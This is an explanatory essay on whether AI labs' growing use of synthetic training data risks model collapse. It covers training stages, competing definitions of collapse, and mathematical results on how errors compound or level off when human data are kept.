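# Will AI labs' reliance on synthetic data keep the risk of model collapse manageable?

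## How model-written text enters training, and why collapse is feared

Model collapse is the degradation of AI models that learn from the output of earlier models. It can affect models that generate images or sound, but most of the debate concerns large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and learn from very large collections of text. People wrote most of the text in the early collections. Developers now also use synthetic data, which is training data that a model has written, rewritten or labelled, even if a person supplied the source text. Data that people wrote or labelled are called human data, or "real data" in much of the literature.

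Developers turn to synthetic data largely because people have not written enough of what a model needs. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper by the company PleIAs and several universities about a fully synthetic training set, reports that web pages contain little explicit reasoning. Meta used model-written examples to train Llama 3.1 to handle long documents, multilingual text and tools such as web search, according to Transformer's 2024 news article *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*. Human examples of these are hard or expensive to get. Whether developers can use more synthetic data without making their models worse depends on where in training they use it and what they do to it first.

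### The stages of training

Training usually begins with pre-training on a huge body of text and continues with fine-tuning on examples, preference training and reinforcement learning. Large companies publish little about the data behind each stage. The Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, released the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models along with the models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

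Pre-training takes the most data. The model receives text as tokens, short chunks often only a few characters long, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of repetitions, the model picks up grammar, facts and styles. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage, mostly from crawled sources, with a new collection of academic PDFs. Its developers then used 100 billion tokens for "mid-training", weighted towards code, mathematics and general knowledge, and another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, these three stages took about 47 of the 56 days of training.

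After pretraining, a model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. All the later stages, together called post-training, shape how it behaves. Its alignment data are the example answers and preference judgements that make it helpful and safe.

Fine-tuning on examples uses the same kind of prediction as pre-training, but on a much smaller and more deliberately prepared set of requests paired with good answers. The reasoning version of Olmo 3, which writes out its steps before it answers, was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million such pairs.

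Preference training uses comparisons, each made up of a request, a better answer and a worse one. Some developers use these to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The Olmo team instead trained its language model directly on comparisons for 200,000 requests, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

Reinforcement learning requires requests but no ready-made answers. The model writes several attempts at each request, and a verifier scores them. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a piece of synthetic data, such as a unit test for code, a proof checker, a reward model or a person. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more probable, so the model learns from its own text by design. Olmo 3's reasoning version used roughly 100,000 requests from mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. The model writes a lot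 of text in this process. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, found that writing the attempts took more time and energy than updating the model on them.

The stages of training are less distinct than they used to be. The Olmo team put instructions and reasoning traces into mid-training to prepare the model for later stages. PleIAs went much further and trained small models in one stage, without separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, on almost 80 billion tokens that other models had written from some 58,000 Wikipedia articles. So the rule of thumb that labs use human text for pre-training and a little synthetic text afterwards no longer describes current practice.

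### Two routes for model-written text

Model-written text reaches these stages when developers generate it on purpose or collect it from the web without knowing that a model wrote it.

The large companies briefly acknowledge that they deliberately train on synthetic data. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to publish a description of their training data under twelve headings, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted statements in response. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* confirms in one sentence that the company uses synthetic data, but gives no amount. Anthropic's public notice on model training lists "data we generate internally", also without an amount. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that tracks what AI developers disclose,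 lists synthetic generation alongside web crawling, licensing, human annotation and data from the company's own products.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model whose training mixture grew out of YandexGPT 5's, divides the pre-training data into three kinds. Natural data are sources such as web pages, books and code. Semi-synthetic data include augmented web pages and solutions that a model generated or corrected for existing problems. Fully synthetic data are tasks and solutions that a model produced from scratch.

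Some synthetic data is made by rephrasing, in which a model rewrites existing text. Suppose a forum post about cleaning a kettle reads: "half vinegar half water, boil, wait 20 min, rinse. not if yours has the old rubber seal, it ate mine." A developer has a model rewrite it in the style of a household manual: "To remove limescale, fill the kettle with equal parts of vinegar and water, boil it, leave it for twenty minutes and rinse it." A person still supplied the facts, while the model supplied the wording and, in this case, dropped the warning about the rubber seal. Recent releases from MiniMax, Kimi and NVIDIA all rely on some form of rephrasing, according to *It's All Training*.

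A model-written answer starts from a request instead of a document. For example, someone asks whether water is safe to drink if the kettle has white flakes in it. A model replies that the flakes are probably limescale and harmless, and the developer stores the request and reply as one fine-tuning example. The Olmo team did this on a large scale. They gathered requests from open collections and had DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, models from two other developers, write reasoning and answers for many of them. For one set of coding problems, they generated up to sixteen answers to each problem and kept those that passed tests written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

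A model can also make preference judgements. For example, one answer to the question about the flakes might explain limescale, while another tells the user to throw the kettle away. A judge model, instructed to choose the more accurate and helpful answer, picks the explanation. The resulting comparison is synthetic data even if people wrote both answers, because a model supplied the label. The developers of Olmo 3's reasoning version did not use a judge at this stage. They took every preferred answer from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected answer from a much weaker one with 0.6 billion, and relied on the gap in ability to make the label right most of the time.

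Producing synthetic data can take substantial computing time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that generating Olmo 3's synthetic post-training data, including discarding requests that were too easy, took about 4.9 million processor-hours on a supercomputer.

Model-written text can enter training through the web without a developer deciding to include it. People publish articles, reviews and code that a chatbot wrote, and crawlers, which are programs that download web pages in bulk, collect them for pre-training. Few pages carry a reliable record of what wrote them, so the developer has to guess whether a model did from the wording, the site or the date. In contrast, a developer who generates text knows which model wrote it and from what source, can check it, and can leave it out of the next model if it turns out badly.

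Conversation logs fall somewhere in between. Anthropic may train on conversations from users who have opted in, including Claude's replies, which the company knows are model-written. Training text can also come from other developers' models. Olmo 3 was deliberately trained on output from Chinese and American models, and any web crawler may collect text from every chatbot that people use to write for the web.

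### The fear

A model learns its training data imperfectly, and it most easily loses the tail, meaning the rare facts, styles and cases. A later model trained on its outputs picks up these slight distortions and adds its own. The distortions may add up over many generations, where a generation is one round of training on data that include earlier models' outputs.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named the effect in a May 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, and the work reached a much wider public when *Nature* published it in July 2024. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text from its predecessors and reported that indiscriminate use of such text causes "irreversible defects". They were concerned with model-written text collected from the web, and asked what would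 happen to later GPT models once such text made up much of what is online. They advised developers to preserve access to the original human data and to keep finding new text that no model had written. They also expected an advantage for anyone who had crawled the web before chatbots became popular.

According to Transformer, the *Nature* paper alarmed many readers so much that they dismissed synthetic data entirely. Gizmodo reported on the day of publication that models could turn original content into "irredeemable gibberish" within a few generations, and the *Wall Street Journal* repeated a comparison with inbreeding. Meanwhile, deliberately using synthetic data, a minor theme in the paper, became normal practice. The forecast therefore has to cover both the text that developers generate for training and the model-written text that enters training data unintentionally.

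### The argument that the risk will stay manageable

Critics of the alarm reply that AI companies do not train models in the way the experiment did. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that many prominent studies of collapse delete all the data after each generation and train the next model purely on its predecessor's output, which they consider unrealistic. Transformer reported the same gap between the *Nature* experiment and industry practice, where synthetic examples supplement human data and go through checks before use. Laid out in full, the case for expecting the risk to stay manageable has four premises:

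1. Developers keep their human data and add to them.
2. Alignment data do not form a long uncorrected loop, in which each model's answers and judgements train the next with nothing from outside to put them right.
3. Deliberate synthetic data start from human sources or pass a check.
4. The losses that remain are small, or developers see them in time to act.

Therefore training can keep growing on synthetic data without serious damage to the models.

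The conclusion depends on all four premises. Developers can put stored human text back into the pre-training mix for every new model, but this does less for post-training, where they often generate fresh answers and comparisons with whatever models are then available. The argument therefore needs a separate premise about loops. The premise about sources and checks covers only text that developers knowingly generate. Unlabelled text from the web has to pass general quality filters instead, and Pablo Villalobos, an AI researcher whom Transformer consulted, expected the filters that already remove spam to remove low-quality AI text too. The last premise covers whatever gets through these checks and filters.

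Researchers dispute every one of these premises. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that keeping human data keeps error bounded in numerous studies, whereas Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse and that a collapsed model is almost impossible to recover. Few long-term studies have followed loops in which models train on one another's output. The PleIAs team, which depends entirely on synthetic data, warns that a source model's unverified errors can enter the training mix. Schaeffer and colleagues think the popular fear is badly overstated, but they still see a real threat to rare cases in the tail of the distribution, which can get worse while an average score stays steady.

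## What counts as collapse, and what would count as manageable

Part of this disagreement comes from differing definitions of "collapse", so researchers who report opposite results can both be right about their own experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 prominent publications on the subject by hand and found eight definitions. Many of the papers never state their definition, and some switch definitions partway through. Anyone who forecasts that the risk will stay manageable therefore has to say which of the eight outcomes they expect developers to avoid.

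### Eight definitions in three families

Three of the definitions concern test loss, a model's average prediction error on human data it has not seen. (Statisticians call it population risk.) They differ in how far it has to rise:

1. Catastrophic rise: synthetic data make test loss climb fast and severely, though papers often set no threshold for "catastrophic".
2. Any rise: test loss ends up higher, by however little, than it would have been with human data alone.
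3. Unlimited rise: test loss keeps growing over the generations and eventually passes any limit.

Four more concern the distribution, meaning the range of things a model produces and how often it produces each:

4. Vanishing variety: the outputs grow more alike with each generation until they are almost identical.
5. Lost or merged modes: a mode is a cluster of similar examples, such as the limericks in a collection of poems, and the model either fails to learn some clusters or blurs two of them together.
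6. Vanishing tail: the model still handles common cases but loses the rare ones.
7. Invented data: the model starts to produce things that have no basis in the original human data.

The remaining definition concerns the return on additional data:

8. Changed scaling law: a scaling law is the regular relation by which test loss falls as developers add data, and collapse means that the relation found with human data no longer holds once synthetic data enter the mix.

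The list is not ordered by severity. A model can meet the "any rise" definition through a change too small for users to notice, while another can lose a whole dialect even as its test loss improves. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) sets a stricter standard than any of the eight. It counts every change in a model's predictions after training on its own output as forgetting, and describes its own explanation of the damage as tautological. Because this standard also counts improvements, it is of no use for judging a forecast.

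The vanishing tail is the easiest effect to explain. Suppose a word makes up one in a million of the words in a collection, and each generation consists of a million words drawn at random from the frequencies of the last. The word has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the next generation. If it does not appear, a model that copies the frequencies it observes gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original collection, so a word with fifty occurrences should last about fifty times as long as a word with one. Real language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so they could in principle recover a lost word, but they would seldom write it.

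### One experiment, several verdicts

The language-model experiment in the *Nature* paper shows how much depends on the definition of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, about 1/250 the size of the larger Olmo 3 model. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then cut the collection into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. The output formed an artificial collection as large as the original, on which they fine-tuned the next model. They continued for nine generations and repeated the whole experiment five times with different random seeds.

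The team tried two settings. In one, each model trained for five passes over its data, and later generations trained on no human text, although human text still served as the prompts. In the other, each model trained for ten passes, and every new generation also received a random 10% of the original data.

The team measured test loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125M scored 115 on the Wikipedia text before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the human articles. The later models did worse than 34 when they got no human text, but showed "only minor degradation" when training kept 10% of the human text. The models that got human text also made twice as many passes over the training data, so the comparison does not isolate how much that text helped.

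It is hard to tell how much worse the models got in the first setting. Shumailov and colleagues give the lost performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which cannot be the perplexity itself, since the first model was already at 34. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated from a graph in the 2023 preprint that perplexity rose, fell back and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Starting from 34, that would be a plateau between 38 and 51, far below the 115 of the model before fine-tuning. The same rise is only about 3% to 12% when expressed as loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so the choice of unit can make the result look more or less serious.

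The models' text looks worse than these numbers would lead a reader to expect. One prompt was a passage about who designed medieval parish church towers. The first model continued it with Gothic-style churches, and the next placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By the fifth generation, the continuation was a long list of languages. The ninth moved from architecture to jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

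Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to measure how probable the generated text was. A growing share of the text was very likely under that model, but a few passages also appeared that it would never have produced. To check whether repeated phrases like the jackrabbits were the cause, the team reran the experiment with a penalty on repetition. The models then avoided repeats by producing poorer continuations, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

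The result is collapse if any rise in test loss counts, and it also fits the definition based on invented data. The loss settled, so it is not collapse in the sense of an unlimited rise. Nobody had set a threshold for a catastrophic rise, so we can't say whether this one qualifies. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the preprint had defined collapse differently, as an early stage in which a model loses the tail of the distribution and a late stage in which it confuses different modes and ends up with little resemblance to the original data. They argue that the experiment shows neither stage.

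Their verdict on the tail is open to doubt. A shrinking tail would make text bunch up around what the first model found most likely, but the way the team generated the text may account for some of the bunching. They used beam search, which follows the five most probable continuations at each step instead of drawing words at random, and so favours conventional wording from the start. The scores also describe only the text that the models wrote. A direct test would measure how well later models could predict rare passages written by people.

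Schaeffer and colleagues describe two other teams that disagreed over whether one graph showed collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on a set of face photographs and a growing stock of its own pictures. Their error measure, which compares generated images with real ones, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because quality had fallen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues defined collapse as error that grows without limit, so they took the same plateau as evidence that keeping the earlier data avoids collapse. Both teams read the graph correctly but used different definitions, so more generations of the same experiment would not have settled the argument.

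### Drift and narrowing in a bell curve

A much simpler model than OPT-125M shows that a rising loss and a vanishing tail are separate events. Each generation in this model is a Gaussian, or bell curve, fully defined by two numbers. The mean is where the curve is centred, and the variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely it spreads.

Suppose adult heights follow a curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm (a variance of 100). We draw 100 heights from this curve, calculate their mean and variance, and discard the heights. We then draw 100 new heights from the curve with the calculated mean and variance, and repeat. This is pure replacement, because each new model is fitted only to the output of the one before it.

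The mean drifts. An average of 100 heights typically misses the true centre by about 1 cm. The next generation starts from this slightly wrong centre and adds a miss of its own, and nothing pulls it back towards 170. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis on the mathematics of such chains, gives the size of the drift for a fixed sample size:

expected squared drift = starting variance × number of generations ÷ sample size

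After 25 generations this comes to 100 × 25 ÷ 100 = 25, and taking the square root gives a drift of about 5 cm. After 100 generations the drift is about 10 cm, and the formula has no upper limit.

Meanwhile the variance shrinks. Each new estimate of it is correct on average, but the errors multiply from one generation to the next, so they don't cancel. If the variance comes out 10% too high in one generation and 10% too low in the next, it ends up at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original. Over many generations it goes to zero, and the curve becomes a spike at a single height. According to Suresh and colleagues, this takes roughly as many generations as there are samples in each, so about a hundred here.

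Shumailov and colleagues proved that the mean drifts and the curve narrows, and measured the damage by the distance between the latest curve and the original. For two bell curves, the squared distance is the squared gap between their means plus the squared gap between their standard deviations. As the curve narrows to a spike, the second term settles at 10² = 100 in any single run, the square of the original standard deviation. (Schaeffer and colleagues print zero for this term, an error that does not affect their conclusion.) The distance therefore grows without limit, on average, because the mean drifts, while the narrowing that wipes out the tail adds only a bounded amount.

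*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) gives two examples in which only the mean or only the variance changes. In the first, each generation estimates the mean and treats the variance as known. If the sample size stays fixed, the error in the mean grows without limit, but the curve keeps its width and therefore its tails. In the second, the mean is known and each generation estimates only the variance, so the curve narrows around the correct centre. In the height example, if the standard deviation fell from 10 cm to 5 cm, the average would still be correct, but the share of people taller than 195 cm would fall from about 1 in 160 to 1 in 3.5 million.

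"Grows without limit" can describe the error in a single run or the average error over all possible runs. Ott proves that in any single run the mean takes smaller steps as the variance shrinks, and eventually settles at a finite, wrong value. The average error still grows forever, because in a few runs the variance becomes very large and the mean drifts a long way. Ott concludes that this chain collapses in the sense of vanishing variety but not in the sense of diverging loss, which contradicts the usual reading of the proof. Xu and colleagues also distrust the average, because language models may go through only a few rounds of this kind of training, whereas the theorem describes infinitely many.

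The bell curve example is a poor guide to how fast a language model would degrade. If the original data follow a bell curve, the only error comes from drawing a finite sample. Shumailov and colleagues list two further sources of error that affect neural networks: limits on what the model can represent and flaws in the training procedure. The example does show that neither a measurement of average error nor a measurement of the tail can replace the other.

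### Other faults that resemble collapse

Several familiar faults can produce similar symptoms in a model that wasn't trained on another model's output. One is mode collapse, in which a single image generator produces only a few kinds of picture even though its training photographs were varied. The term is older than "model collapse", and researchers sometimes also use it for the lost or merged modes in the list above, which adds to the confusion.

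Overfitting can also occur in a single model, when the model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. A related fault is memorisation, in which a model reproduces training examples instead of generating new ones. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) treats research on memorisation as separate from research on collapse. In a chain of models, though, overfitting can make collapse worse. Shumailov and colleagues point out that an overfitted model may assign high probability to things its data never covered. It then generates them, and the next model learns them as if they were real.

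Ordinary factual errors are the easiest to mistake for collapse, because chatbots make so many. In the church-tower example, the first model, fine-tuned only on human text, described a church as an example of 18th-century architecture and in the same sentence dated it to the late 19th century. A false statement by itself is therefore not evidence of collapse. There is evidence of collapse if false statements become more common when models train on earlier models' output, but not when otherwise identical models train on human data.

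The same comparison distinguishes collapse from two other problems that Shumailov and colleagues discuss. In catastrophic forgetting, a model loses old abilities as it learns new tasks, whether people or models wrote the new material. In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds harmful examples to the training data. The comparison is expensive for developers because they have to train a second model that they don't intend to release.

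### Three levels of "manageable"

"Manageable" is as loose a word as "collapse", and a forecast that leaves it undefined can hardly turn out wrong. The working definition here has three levels, and a forecaster can give a different answer on each:

- Level A: synthetic data cause no lasting fall in overall capability.
- Level B: there is no growing loss on rare cases or in variety.
- Level C: added synthetic data still bring gains worth their cost.

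Level A covers what most people fear when they hear about collapse. It compares a model with the one the same developer could have built without the synthetic data. Because the loss must be "lasting", level A still holds if a bad batch of generated text makes one model worse and the developer removes it before training the next. A permanent plateau below the standard breaks level A, even if performance never falls further. Level A is therefore stricter than a ban on unlimited rises in test loss, and the OPT-125M chain without human text would fail it. It is more lenient than a ban on any rise, because a model that predicts casual web text slightly less well but has become much better at mathematics and programming has not lost overall capability.

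Level B covers vanishing variety, lost modes and the vanishing tail, but only when the loss is growing. Model-written text may be somewhat narrower than human text from the start. If that gap stays the same from one generation to the next, a developer can measure it and decide whether to accept it. If it widens each time, the forecast fails at this level. Rare cases and variety need separate measurements, because a model may predict an unusual turn of phrase quite well in a test yet never use one when it writes. Invented data can fall under either level, depending on whether the inventions spread through everything a model writes or stay confined to obscure subjects.

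Level C corresponds to the changed scaling law, but only when the change is for the worse. Suppose a developer generates another trillion tokens and the next model is no better. Nothing has collapsed, and levels A and B both hold, but the developer has spent money on computing that could have paid for a longer training run or for people to write. For a forecast about whether training can keep growing, this failure matters as much as actual damage would.

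A forecaster can say yes to level A and no to level B without contradiction, because overall capability is an average in which rare cases carry little weight. For example, a test might consist of 99% common material, on which a model has a loss of 2.00, and 1% rare material, on which its loss is 4.00, for an average of 2.020. The next model trains on more synthetic data. Its loss on the common material falls to 1.99 and its loss on the rare material rises by a fifth, to 4.80, so the average falls to 2.018. The new model is better by the usual measure, which gives the developer no reason to look further. For this reason, Schaeffer and colleagues recommend considering tail risk, the average loss on rare cases alone, and their own forecast makes a similar distinction.

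Some users mostly need the rare 1%. Shumailov et al. and Schaeffer et al. both warn that improbable cases in the data often concern marginalised groups, so a model can get worse for those groups while it improves for everyone else. Most readers of the rephrased kettle instructions would not notice that the warning about the rubber seal was missing, because most of them do not own that kettle.

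## When errors compound over generations and when they level off

The case for optimism first assumes that developers keep their human data and add to it. In the height example, nobody kept any data, and the bell curve drifted and narrowed. How much keeping the data helps depends on what errors arise in each generation and how much of that error the next model inherits.

### Where the errors come from

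Shumailov and colleagues list three sources of error: finite samples, limited models and imperfect training. The height example involves only the first. Sampling error shrinks with more data, so using 10,000 heights instead of 100 would cut the typical error from 1 cm to 1 mm.

More data does not help a model that is too simple for what it has to learn. Suppose the sample includes small children, so that heights cluster around 100 cm and 170 cm. A single bell curve fitted to this sample generates many heights near 135 cm, which hardly anyone in the sample has. The next model learns from these generated heights. A more flexible model, such as one that combines two bell curves, would avoid this error.

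Training can go wrong even when the model is flexible enough. The program that adjusts the parameters may stop too early or settle on values that are good but not the best.

Errors from a model's own limitations tend to compound faster than sampling errors. Sampling errors point in random directions and partly cancel, so ten errors of 1 cm typically add up to about 3 cm. A model's limitations tend to cause errors in the same direction every generation, and ten of those would add up to 10 cm. Many of the exact results on collapse cover only sampling error, so they may understate how fast a neural network would get worse.

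### Replacement, accumulation and fixed-size samples

Under replacement, each model trains only on its predecessor's output, while under accumulation, each new batch of output is added to a collection that still contains the original human data. If all batches are the same size, the human share of the collection falls to a half in the second generation and a tenth in the tenth. Developers can also keep all the data but train each model on a random sample of fixed size, since computing budgets limit how much text a model can process.

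Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Imagine predicting the rents of flats from their floor area, age and so on. In the human data, each rent is the true weighted sum plus some random noise. The first model estimates the weights from these rents. It then produces new rents for the same flats, with noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those. The first model's error, not counting the noise that no model could predict, is

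first error = noise variance × number of features ÷ (number of flats − number of features − 1)

With 10 features and 111 flats, this is a tenth of the noise variance. Earlier work had already shown that replacement adds the same amount again in every generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that accumulation multiplies the first error by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, with one term for each generation. They also describe a halfway case, in which each model gets a growing amount of data but all of it comes from the previous model. Relative to the first generation, the errors are:

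| Training data | 10th generation | 100th generation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest output only, constant amount (replacement) | 10 | 100 | none |
| Newest output only, growing amount | 2.93 | 5.19 | none |
| All earlier data plus newest output (accumulation) | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

The newest batch of rents reflects the previous model's weights plus some new noise. In the tenth generation, this batch is a tenth of the collection, so its noise moves the estimated weights a tenth as far as it would under replacement. Because the error is squared, that generation adds only a hundredth of the first error. These additions shrink so quickly that the total error stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first error. In the halfway case, the tenth generation adds a tenth of the first error, and the additions shrink so slowly that the total has no upper limit.

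The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the features are independent with equal spread, and that there are at least two more flats than features. Under these assumptions the model is never too simple and the training never fails, so the only error left is sampling error.

Even then, accumulation does not undo earlier errors. Each model starts from its predecessor's weights and takes a smaller random step, with nothing to move it back towards the truth. Collecting ten batches of human rents would have cut the error to about a tenth of the first model's, whereas ten accumulated generations raise it by 55%. Test loss levels off instead of rising without limit, but this would still fail level A, because the first model, trained on human data alone, was better. However, the synthetic rents contain no information that the original ones lacked, so the regression leaves out any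 benefit that would lead a developer to generate data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Test loss rose under replacement for every model and setting they tried. In the tenth generation of replacement, one model generated the sentence "When she finished eating it, she tasted it all up." Under accumulation, test loss stayed level or fell.

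Models trained on accumulated data also had more text and more training steps, which could have explained their advantage. The team ran the halfway case to control for this, and the models still got worse, though more slowly than under plain replacement. A remaining limitation is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the experiment's "real" data were already synthetic and probably had a thinner tail than human writing.

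The results for other kinds of data were more mixed. A model that generates the shapes of drug molecules kept a roughly constant loss over eight generations of accumulation. An image generator trained on photographs of celebrities got steadily worse, although much more slowly than under replacement. Its faces still varied in major features such as gender, but it seemed to have stopped generating glasses and accessories. Keeping the original photographs in the training set was not enough to preserve these details, the kind of loss that level B covers.

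Accumulation also requires the training set to grow with every generation. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the training set can't grow, comparing replacement, accumulation and fixed-size samples on three tasks: fitting bell curves in several dimensions, estimating a distribution without assuming its shape, and fine-tuning language models. Replacement led to collapse on all three. Under accumulation, test loss did not diverge, even though the human share of the data approached zero. With fixed-size samples, the models slowly got worse.

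This decline makes sense because the sample never grows, so sampling errors don't shrink from one generation to the next, and each model's output adds its error to the collection. The share of human text in a random sample also falls, to 10% in the tenth generation and 1% in the hundredth if the batches are equal. But developers can reserve part of every training run for human data instead of sampling at random.

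### What a steady share of human data does

A toy model, made up for illustration, shows what such a reserve does. Suppose each generation adds an error e to what it inherits. A share a of its training data is fresh human data without any error, so it inherits only the rest:

new error = (1 − a) × old error + e

The error stops growing when fresh human data removes as much error as each generation adds. If a is the fresh share of the training data and e is the error added per generation, this happens when a × error = e, so the error levels off at e/a. That is 2e when half the data is fresh, 10e when 10% is fresh, and 100e when 1% is fresh. The error keeps growing if there is no fresh data.

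The error takes a long time to reach these levels when a is small. After ten generations it is 6.5e with 10% human data, 9.6e with 1% and 10e with none. A 1% share is therefore barely better than none at that point, and its advantage becomes clear only over a hundred generations or more. Whether 10e is tolerable depends on the size of e, which the toy model does not determine.

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, derived a similar law for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. An error made m generations ago is multiplied by (1 − a)^(2m), where a is the fraction of fresh data. After ten generations, about 12% of an error remains if 10% of the data are fresh, and about a millionth remains if half are fresh. The exponent contains a 2 because their measure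 of error behaves like a squared distance. On this measure, if every generation adds the same error, the total builds up to about 5 times that error with 10% fresh data and 50 times with 1%, up to constant factors that the theory does not determine.

A test of the theory used artificial data with several clusters. After twenty generations with 10% fresh data, the clusters had dispersed. With 50% they had spread but were still recognisable, and with 90% they stayed stable. The theory applies only if each generation learns its training data accurately, which may take an enormous number of examples when the data is complex.

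A second paper, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026), shows where such a chain ends up. Diffusion models usually stop just before removing all the noise, because the last steps are numerically unstable, and this leaves a slight blur. Khelifa and colleagues proved that the blur alone causes drift, even if every model learns perfectly. With a constant share of fresh data, the chain settles on a fixed mixture of more and less blurred copies of the original data. At 10% fresh data, about 35% of this mixture has been blurred more than ten times.

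The blur damages fine structure much more than coarse structure. Two neighbouring clusters can merge while the overall average and spread hardly change. This mechanism does not apply to language models, because they choose tokens and add no such blur. But it shows that detail can be lost even when fresh data stop the whole distribution from drifting.

### Rare items go first

The one-in-a-million word had a 37% chance of dropping out in a single generation, but the risk falls quickly for more common items. An item expected to appear three times in a sample is missing about 5% of the time, and one expected to appear ten times is missing from only one in 22,000 samples. Sampling error therefore removes the rarest items in the first few generations and has little effect on the rest.

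Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) showed in *Lost in Retraining* that if each generation of a model trains only on the previous generation's output and copies the frequencies in that sample, one item eventually makes up everything the model produces. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its initial share, so a word that starts as 5% of the text has a 5% chance of becoming the only word.

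Total collapse of this kind is very slow. Jangjoo and colleagues ran simulations in which each data point is a row of coins, and counted the generations until every coin in every row showed the same face. That number was roughly proportional to the number of rows times the number of coins per row. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, the standard measure of how varied a source is, so the number of generations is roughly proportional to the amount of data times the entropy. A million rows of twenty coins would take around twenty million generations to collapse completely, although a rare item can disappear in one generation.

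This estimate is reassuring only about sampling error. The OPT-125M chain was producing text about multicoloured jackrabbits by the ninth generation, far too early for sampling error alone to have been the cause. Jangjoo and colleagues also found that, at the same sample size, variety shrinks faster in models with more parameters.

When all data is kept, rare items stay in the collection for good. Every model trains on them if it uses the whole collection, but a model that uses a fixed-size sample may miss them. By the tenth generation, a sentence that occurs once in the human data has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample. If each generation instead gets 10% fresh human data and discards the older data, an item that should occur once per full sample turns up in the fresh part about once every ten generations. The item can therefore return after being lost, but most models in the chain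 will train on it only if their predecessors' output happened to include it.

### When further data stop helping

The most serious objection to the first premise is that human data may not protect a model if a constant share of its training data is synthetic. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, which it defines as a change in the scaling law such that the model stops improving as the training set grows.

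They also used regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture instead of a chain of generations. Human and synthetic data follow two different rules. In the rent example, the synthetic rents might put too much weight on floor area. A regression on the mixture learns a blend of the two rules. If 10% of the data are synthetic, the blend lies 10% of the way from the true rule to the wrong one. With more data in the same proportions, the model estimates the blend more precisely, but the blend stays where it is. When data are plentiful, the error that remains is approximately

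error floor = (synthetic share)² × mismatch

where the mismatch is the average squared gap between what the two rules predict. It is also the error of a model trained on unlimited synthetic data alone.

At 10% synthetic data the floor is a hundredth of the mismatch, and at 1% it is a ten-thousandth. A floor this low matters only when the other errors are very small. If the mismatch is as large as the noise variance in the human rents, sampling error falls below the floor at about 100 flats per feature with 10% synthetic data, and at about 10,000 with 1%. So the claim about 1% is correct under the definition Dohmatob and colleagues use, but it gives little indication of how much worse a model would be.

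Giving the synthetic data less weight lowers the error floor but removes it only if the weight goes to zero as the data grow. Any training data that follow a different rule from the test data produce such a floor, including human text from the wrong period or on the wrong subjects. If a developer wants a model that solves mathematics problems, checked synthetic solutions may be closer to that goal than the average web page.

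Dohmatob and colleagues also asked whether synthetic data harm larger models less. They approximated neural networks of different sizes with a regression on random combinations of the features. When the synthetic data were clearly inaccurate, they harmed larger models more, up to the interpolation threshold, where a model has as many parameters as training examples and can fit every example exactly. Beyond that threshold, larger models became more robust, though never immune. They report that experiments with GPT-2 and small image classifiers agree with the theory.

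It is unclear which side of the threshold language models fall on. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on far more tokens than it has parameters, so a simple count puts it well below the threshold, where greater size makes collapse worse. But tokens in a text depend heavily on one another, so they are not the separate examples the theory assumes. The GPT-2 experiment does not settle the question for large models. It also did not test human text, because another language model, Mixtral, wrote its stories.

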